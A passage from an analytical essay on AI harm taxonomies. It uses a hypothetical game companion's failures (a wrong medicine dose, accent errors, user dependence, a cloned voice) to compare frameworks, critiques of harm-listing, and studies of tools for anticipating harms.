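The wrong dose belongs under "false facts" if the model simply produced a figure, but under "wrong calculations" if it tried to work out the dose from the girl's weight. Choosing "deployment bias" means assuming the studio never meant Odile to answer medical questions. If its advertisements promised help with anything, the father used the product as intended, and the fault lies elsewhere. In Shelby's taxonomy, the event fits better under health than under "information harms", because Shelby and colleagues describe societal harms as usually indirect and cumulative, and this was one wrong answer to one father. If he had checked the packet first, nobody would have been hurt, so Shelby's column would be empty, but Weidinger's would still list a risk.

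The boy's friends may have dropped him before he turned to Odile, in which case the game did not cause his isolation and may have eased it. Shelby's "loss of agency or control" would be a reasonable alternative if he wanted to stop playing and could not. Suresh and Guttag's "measurement bias" applies only because the studio treated long sessions as a sign of enjoyment. Without that detail, their framework would have no category for him.

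Readers may disagree about whether the boy's grief is a harm of the update at all. His parents might think the real harm was his attachment, which the update helped to end. A rule that protects teenagers from becoming dependent on a chatbot can still hurt those who already are. Rowe and colleagues found, for example, a small rise in posts about grief when Character.AI restricted users under 18 in October 2025.

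The cloned voice fits "impersonation" a little awkwardly, since Hutiri and colleagues define it as pretending to be a specific person for entertainment or fraud, and the teammate probably wouldn't call this entertainment. Their list of motives is more helpful because it includes trolling. "Identity hijack" would be wrong, because the attacker needed her voice in particular, not just any voice with the same qualities.

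### Repairs and victims

Suresh and Guttag's column is the most useful for an engineer. To fix the misheard accent, the studio needs more recordings from the north-east, transcribed by people who understand the accent. To change the thieves, it could give extra weight to stories with other kinds of villain, since more adventure novels of the same kind would not help. It could also stop using session length to judge whether players are enjoying themselves. But the label "deployment bias" does not indicate that a small girl is in hospital.

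The daughter appears only in the columns that classify harms. Shelby's entry concerns somebody's health, and Hutiri's distinguishes the father, who heard the wrong dose, from the daughter, who took it. The exposure scheme can also include the boy's friends, who may miss him although they have never spoken to Odile.

A conversion table between the two approaches would not let an engineer look up the source of each harm, because events that share a category in one can be classified differently in the other. Of the six events, the wrong dose, the dropped friends and the grief are all "diminished health and well-being" in Shelby's column. In Suresh and Guttag's column, the wrong dose is deployment bias, the dropped friends are measurement bias, and the grief has no category.

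Conversion from source to harm also fails, because one source can lead to different harms. Suppose another company uses the studio's speech recognition in job interviews, and a court uses it to transcribe testimony. The shortage of north-eastern recordings is still the source, but one speaker may be turned down for a job and another may have her evidence misreported. Shelby and colleagues would classify the lost job opportunity as an allocative harm, and they list court transcription errors under political and civic harms. A company that keeps a register of incidents therefore needs separate fields for the source and the harm, and somebody has to investigate each case to fill in both.

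Correctly identifying the source of a harm does not always reveal the best remedy. Weidinger and colleagues make this point about leaks of private data, which a developer can reduce by cleaning the training text but also by restricting access to the model. The studio could likewise leave the novels unchanged and assign accents to Odile's characters at random. Suresh and Guttag have no category for the boy's grief, but Rowe and colleagues report remedies that other researchers had proposed: advance notice, a gradual withdrawal and a copy of the conversations that users can keep. Rowe and colleagues' Reddit data suggests that these would meet the needs grieving users mentioned most often.

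### Four ways to adapt a framework

If the studio now wants a list of harms for its next game, the easiest way to make one is to keep an existing taxonomy and write a game example beside each entry. A small team could probably do this for Shelby's 20 sub-types in a day or two. Smith and colleagues did something similar for generative AI in general. This method typically misses harms that the old list lacks or that are hidden within a broad category. If the team had already written "wrong medicine dose" beside "diminished health and well-being", nothing would prompt it to add grief. Hutiri and colleagues also found general taxonomies hard to extend because the reasoning behind their categories is not explicit, so it can be unclear where a new harm belongs.

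Their own solution was to add a dimension for how a person is exposed to the system. This reveals differences that a plain list does not show, but it multiplies the work. Shelby's 20 sub-types combined with four kinds of exposure give 80 combinations, and adding Hutiri's four kinds of intent gives 320. Somebody would have to check them all, even though most would be empty. Each change to the scheme also means relabelling all the earlier cases.

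The dimension has this blind spot because of the cases it was drawn from. None of Hutiri's 35 incidents involved exclusion. The researchers included the category because they thought such harms were likely and had seen them in earlier taxonomies. They acknowledge that their method can trace how a harm came about only after it has happened. A dimension chosen for one product may also be less informative for another, and exposure explains very little about the boy's case, though it explains a good deal about the cloned voice.

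Rebuilding the categories from the domain's own data used to be slow, but language models have made it much cheaper. Rowe and colleagues spent $3,515 on computing, about three quarters of it to pick out relevant posts from more than five million. At the same rate, a studio could sort 100,000 support messages for about $46. Human time now costs more than computing. The researchers labelled 434 posts by hand just to develop the instructions for selecting posts, and then had to check the results of every later step.

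This method would be the most likely of the four to find the grief, provided the boy or others like him wrote about it. It would probably miss the thieves, because few players hear enough stories to notice the pattern. It also can't identify harms from a game that nobody has played yet. The harms it highlights still depend on who does the work, and Rowe and colleagues concede that labour economists or environmental scientists might have emphasised quite different harms in the same posts.

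Generating scenarios, as La Malfa and colleagues did for workplace agents, avoids the wait for data. The studio could give a language model descriptions of 200 quests and ask for four things that might go wrong in each. The computing would cost little, and a person who spent a minute reading each of the 800 scenarios would need about 13 hours. The advantage over the two methods that depend on incidents or complaints is that nobody has to be hurt first.

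However, a model tends to write scenarios about the kinds of harm its instructions mention. It may also write many versions of a familiar problem and miss unfamiliar ones entirely, as La Malfa and colleagues' empty category for geopolitical and security risks suggests. It therefore makes sense for a studio to generate scenarios before release and start collecting players' complaints immediately afterwards.

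### HARM66+ and mapping in both directions

*In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (Khan and Prithula, 2026) proposes HARM66+, a general vocabulary that people in any field can connect to their own list of harms. It has more than 66 types of harm in 11 categories. Five categories concern systems outside the individual, such as infrastructure and the environment, and six concern individual people.

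Forward mapping starts with a harm from the field and finds the general entries that match it. In Khan and Prithula's example, students lose agency because software makes decisions about them. This harm directly matches "loss of individual control, agency, and choice" and, under some conditions, "algorithmic discrimination". Reverse mapping starts with the general list and checks each entry against the field. For the students, it adds breach of trust and failures of due process, which nobody had named.

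Forward mapping works unevenly for Odile. The cloned voice fits "personality theft" and "defamation and public shaming" very well, and the boy's isolation has its own entry. The best match for the misheard accent is "algorithmic discrimination and bias against individual", but that entry is listed under financial or occupational harm, and the player lost neither money nor work. The thieves have no good match, because no entry covers stereotypes about a group. Grief would go under "mental health harm".

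Reverse mapping is more valuable here. The list includes the loss of medical privacy and of social privacy, which would lead the studio to check who can read the father's question about his daughter and the boy's nightly conversations. None of the six events involves privacy, even though Odile stores what players tell it. A search through complaints could easily have missed a privacy problem, since players don't know who reads their conversations. Reverse mapping would also bring up environmental damage, for which Rowe's taxonomy has no category.

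So with HARM66+ the studio can consider a harm that nobody has reported, which it could not do with methods that depend on incidents and complaints. But HARM66+ still has the weakness of old lists, because a team that reached "mental health harm" might write down the boy's dependence and move on without considering what happens when Odile forgets him. HARM66+ keeps its upper levels fixed but allows new entries below them, so the studio could add grief once it had learned about it from another source.

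The evidence for the taxonomy is thin. Khan and Prithula state that it covers all the harms in more than 1,500 incidents from the AIAAIC database, and they also tried it on 16 works of science fiction. But a list with entries as broad as "mental health harm" can fit almost any incident after the fact, so this coverage doesn't show that the list would have helped a tester anticipate those harms. To check that the categories were distinct, they considered whether removing each one would leave some harms impossible to express. This can show that each category is needed, but not that the categories don't overlap. They report no test of whether independent coders would choose the same entries.

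They also rated how strongly 11 ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and the ethics of care, condemn each category of harm, and they cite the agreement between theories as support for using the list across cultures. The published averages match a scale of three points for direct condemnation, two for indirect and one for conditional. The statistical tests compare these averages with zero. Since every theory received at least one point for every category, the tests were bound to give a significant result, and the very small p-values add no evidence beyond the ratings themselves.

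A studio can still use HARM66+ as a second check. It would do better to start with generated scenarios or players' complaints, and then go through HARM66+ for harms they don't include.

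## Assumptions the frameworks share, and the objections to them

Critics have questioned several assumptions that most harm frameworks share, including the assumption that a list of harms is worth making. All the methods available to the game studio in the previous section depended on this assumption.

### Whether developers can list harms in advance

Researchers have written separate taxonomies for language models, speech generators, agents and other technologies. Berman and colleagues (2024) object that dividing harms by technology treats the technology as the main cause of harm and its developer as the person who should deal with it. They suggest imagining taxonomies for social settings instead. For example, a taxonomy for schools might cover a chatbot, a camera and a marking program together, and start from what pupils could lose.

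They also argue that harms depend so much on the setting that predictions are difficult and nobody can verify them. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) describes an example from 2020, when the UK government cancelled A-level exams because of Covid-19 and used an algorithm to predict students' grades. About 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and poorer students suffered disproportionately. The damage was serious because these grades largely decide university places, whereas the same calculation in a statistician's report might have hurt nobody.

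Berman and colleagues would therefore put governance first, though they leave the practical details open. The people affected by a system would help monitor it and decide what to do about its effects, and taxonomies would only support that work. Khan and Prithula take nearly the opposite view, that a good taxonomy can make harm "explicit, enumerable, and analytically tractable".

*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports that safety engineering, which tries to anticipate harm, has significantly reduced accidents and failures in aerospace and medical devices. Analysts using one of its methods, system theoretic process analysis, first identify what the people involved could lose. They then map who controls what and what feedback those people receive, and look for actions that would be unsafe if they were wrong, late or missing. At the game studio,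 they might notice that nobody receives a warning when a player asks the innkeeper about medicine.

This method already takes the setting into account, so it avoids much of Berman and colleagues' criticism. But aviation also has strict regulators and investigates its crashes, so advance analysis can't be the only reason for its safety. The 30 practitioners whom Rismani and colleagues interviewed at six companies saw value in such structured methods, but the interviews also showed that it would be hard to fit them into their industry's fast pace.

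Most of the harms that Li and colleagues found in real AI incidents were already in earlier taxonomies. The main counterexample is grief over discontinued AI companions, which Rowe and colleagues found on Reddit. So people can predict many kinds of harm and later check those predictions. They are much worse at predicting how often a harm will occur in a particular setting, or whom it will affect.

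Governance after release has limits too. Monitoring comes too late for irreversible harms, such as the loss of 15 years of family photographs. Some victims also don't form a community that could take part in governance. For example, a woman who doesn't know that a deepfake of her exists can't help decide what to do about it. Developers therefore still need a list of possible harms before release, particularly irreversible ones, but they shouldn't treat it as a forecast.

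### Whether harms are separate and comparable

Suppose a company's speech recognition software gets 10% of words wrong in English and 40% wrong in an Indigenous language. Shelby's taxonomy would class this as a quality-of-service harm, and the obvious remedy is to collect more recordings. But Berman and colleagues point out that some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities care more about managing their cultural knowledge, including language data, so they can pass it on to later generations. If the company collects recordings without their agreement and the error rate falls to 15%, that improvement will not reflect the community's loss of control over language data it holds in common.

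Berman and colleagues call such harms incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. They object that taxonomies present harms as independent items that developers can trade against one another.

Engineers do compare unlike harms, however. In failure mode and effects analysis, they score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply:

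priority = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

A deadly but very rare failure might score 10 × 1 × 5 = 50, and a trivial but constant one 1 × 10 × 5 = 50. The scores help a team decide what to examine first, but hardly anyone would conclude that the two failures matter equally. (The third score has to rise as detection gets harder. Rismani and colleagues describe the reverse, which would prioritize the faults that are easiest to spot.) Khan and Prithula also record how long a harm lasts and whether it is reversible. That helps when comparing two injuries, but not when comparing an injury with a community's loss of control.

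The company still has to choose, because leaving the software as it is also has drawbacks. Some speakers of the language may want a better product and disagree with their community's leaders. Berman and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest on who should decide. They want the community to lead, and they accept that a taxonomy can help developers identify whom to consult. Separate categories are useful for that purpose, but adding them up into a total amount of harm is not justified.

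### Wrongs without harm

*Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) argues that some injustices are not harms. It uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between harming someone, which sets back their interests, and wronging them, which treats them unjustly. In an example similar to one in the paper, Company A's hiring software rejects a qualified applicant because she belongs to a legally protected group. She dislikes the company, would have refused the job anyway, and gladly accepts an offer from Company B. Company A has wronged her, but she is no worse off. She may never learn why it rejected her, so her case is unlikely to reach an incident database.

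A person can also be harmed without being wronged. An automated system may select an employee for redundancy on fair grounds, or recommend a radiation dose that injures a cancer patient during proper treatment.

Another of their examples is less convincing. A hospital program used the cost of patients' care to measure how ill they were, and so assigned too little extra care to Black patients. Diberardino and colleagues argue that the program also wronged white patients, including those who benefited, because it treated them unjustly. Black patients have an obvious complaint, but it is hard to see why white patients who received too much help would have one.

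A defender of harm frameworks could reply that everyone has an interest in fair treatment, so Company A did harm the applicant. Feinberg thought that few wrongs are entirely harmless. But if every injustice counts as a setback to an interest, the word "harm" no longer distinguishes a lost job from a violation of someone's rights, and these may need different responses. Diberardino and colleagues say that developers should not build a system if they can reasonably expect it to wrong people. Other harms are sometimes unavoidable, and developers should reduce them.

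The distinction between harms and wrongs also clarifies the earlier dispute about representational harm. Corvi and colleagues count a demeaning sentence as harmful as soon as a system generates it. If they called it a wrong instead, they would not have to show that it made anyone's life worse, although a critic could still ask who had wronged whom. A team can keep its list of harms and also ask whether a system would treat anyone unjustly, even if nobody ended up worse off.

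### Worse than what?

On Feinberg's account, a harm leaves someone worse off than they would otherwise have been. Suppose a lonely man rates his well-being at 4 out of 10 when he has no company, 5 when he talks to a chatbot and 7 when he sees a friend. The chatbot has helped him if he would otherwise have been alone, but harmed him if he stopped seeing his friend because of it. If he had no friend to see, the chatbot did less good than a friend would have, but that alone isn't a harm.

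By Knox and colleagues' definition, the chatbot also harmed him if a more responsibly designed one would have raised his well-being to 6. Experimental results also depend on the comparison. The trial of a companion compared it with word games, and the trial of a therapy chatbot compared it with a waiting list.

The comparison can also excuse conduct that seems harmful. If the man would otherwise have used a rival chatbot that left him at 2, a manipulative one that leaves him at 3 has not harmed him on this account, because he would have been worse off without it. Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. Any company could defend itself by pointing to a worse competitor. Diberardino and colleagues mention alternative accounts, including one on which harming people means putting them in a bad state, whatever else might have happened. That account rules out this defence, but someone then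 has to decide how bad the state must be.

Developers also disagree about which harms to attribute to an AI feature. In the user study for *Farsight* (2024), a tool that suggests possible harms to people designing AI features, the tool suggested that students who don't use a maths tutoring app might feel left behind. Some participants considered such harms crucial, while others objected to counting harms that occur where there is no AI feature. A taxonomy can't settle that disagreement, but each entry in a company's register of harms could state what the product is being compared with. For an AI companion, an evening without it may be the right comparison when deciding whether to offer it at all, while a better-designed companion may be the right one when judging whether the company took enough care.

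### Whose idea of harm the lists contain

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined classifications of disease, race and nursing work, and argued that every set of categories favours some points of view and hides others. A detailed list of nurses' tasks, for example, made more of their work visible to hospital managers but also easier to monitor. A list of AI harms can similarly affect which complaints receive money and attention. Berman and colleagues warn that such choices become harder to challenge once they are part of a standard test.

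Shelby and colleagues say that the Eurocentric outlook of their sources affects which experiences people can recognise as harm, and they prioritised marginalised communities' own accounts where possible.

Examples from elsewhere suggest that the problem lies more in what people put under the main headings than in the headings themselves. In Darapaneni and colleagues' 2026 example, someone asks about a public benefit in Santali and gets no answer, which fits "service or benefit loss". The dispute over Indigenous language data fits "cultural harms", which include the loss of cultural property. But a developer in California who reads those headings may not think of either case.

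Collecting evidence from more countries helps, but the results still depend on the researchers' definitions. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) examines the harms that news media around the world prioritise. The researchers give a language model each article with a fixed definition of a negative impact, and ask for one sentence on each impact. Journalists choose the events, but the researchers' definition determines which parts of a story count. The rules in *Whose Risks Count?* matter just as much. It counts any malfunction of an AI system as an AI harm, but excludes investors' claims that a company misled them about its AI, because the alleged harm comes from the company's statement.

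Diberardino and colleagues recommend consulting a wide range of people, and give the example of vaccine passports. These can seem harmless to a designer who has always trusted doctors. But members of groups with a history of medical mistreatment may have good reason to avoid vaccination, and the passports could then exclude them from public places. Consultation can't settle every case, because, as Diberardino and colleagues also note, people sometimes adapt to bad conditions and no longer feel that anything is wrong. Their answers are still evidence about harm, but harm may exist even when no one complains.

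### Whether lists widen people's attention

Shelby and colleagues describe their own work as paradoxical, because a taxonomy can make a team less dependent on what its members happen to think of but can also "hinder practitioners' imagination". Several experiments are relevant to this, though none tests a list of harms by itself.

The Farsight study came closest, with 42 people at Google who had experience writing prompts for language models. Each first spent up to ten minutes, without help, listing possible harms of an email summariser. They then used one of three aids to consider software that detects toxic text, and finally listed harms of an article summariser, again without help. Fourteen people used Farsight, 14 a simpler version called Farsight Lite, and 14 a document that combined Shelby's 20 sub-types with Microsoft's guidance on harms.

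People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms in the last task than in the first, and those who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the document listed 0.14 fewer. The researchers suspect that the document was tiring, since three of its users listed noticeably fewer harms afterwards. Every group had an aid, so the study can't show whether the document was better or worse than no aid.

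The document did affect how people thought. Some called the taxonomy a "mental checklist" that gave them words for harms, and some began to think more about under-represented groups. More of them also considered high-stakes uses and people affected indirectly. So the taxonomy may have changed which harms they considered without increasing the number.

The researchers found no significant change in how likely or severe the harms were. But their seven raters agreed only slightly more often than by chance, with average kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. With ratings that inconsistent, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

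*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) studied teams instead of individuals. In ten workshops, 54 people discussed either a companion chatbot or a system for allocating kidneys. Half the workshops had an AI assistant with instructions based on Weidinger and colleagues' six risk areas, so that it could suggest categories the team had missed.

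| | Chatbot, with AI | Chatbot, without AI | Kidneys, with AI | Kidneys, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 68 | 29 | 33 | 27 |
| Risks | 96 | 80 | 46 | 42 |
| Ways to reduce risks | 78 | 54 | 59 | 29 |
| Total | 242 | 163 | 138 | 98 |

The paper reports that AI increased the total number of ideas by 48% for the chatbot, but the number of risks rose by only 20%. Half of the additional ideas were benefits. For the kidney system, it reports a 22% increase in the total, although its counts imply 41%. The number of risks rose by 10%. With only three chatbot workshops in each condition, one talkative team could have accounted for much of the difference.

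For the chatbot, teams with AI identified risks that were no more novel than those identified by teams without it. Govers and colleagues observed that the risks people came up with themselves were more often systemic and long-term, while those the AI suggested were mostly about what the model could or couldn't do. The teams with AI also felt less anxious about the chatbot and more comfortable recommending it. This may be because they knew better how to reduce the risks, but it would be worrying if an exercise meant to find harms mainly reassured people.

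Stories may broaden attention more than categories do. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 79.1% of the harms named by people who had read no stories concerned privacy and well-being. People who read short AI-generated stories about healthcare products spread their answers more evenly over 17 types of harm, though the researchers still needed a taxonomy to detect the difference. An even spread isn't always better, since privacy may be the main danger of a particular product.

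The AHA! method builds a grid with the people a system could affect in rows and the system's possible errors in columns, then writes an unfinished story for each cell, such as one about a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejects. For five imagined systems, 98 paid online workers and the language model GPT-3 completed the stories, describing 4,113 harms. The combined list was more diverse than either the workers' or the model's alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but noted that the work had changed from imagining harms to checking a long list of them.

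Reports of real incidents can also help if they are relevant enough to the product. Participants in Govers and colleagues' workshops valued reports of romance fraud involving chatbots, but some Farsight users found its incident reports irrelevant and slow to read. These aids only help people who use them, so *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) proposes memorable "sticky stories" for practitioners whom checklists fail to engage.

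A better test of Shelby's worry would give similar teams the same product and the same amount of time, but give only half of them a taxonomy. *Privy* (2025) has part of this design. It offers the same taxonomy of privacy risks as a worksheet and as an interactive AI tool, which separates the effect of the format from the effect of the taxonomy. Until someone runs the full comparison, teams could write down their own ideas before they open a taxonomy. Several of Govers and colleagues' participants preferred to come up with their own ideas before using the AI, and working in this order gives teams a record of what the taxonomy added.
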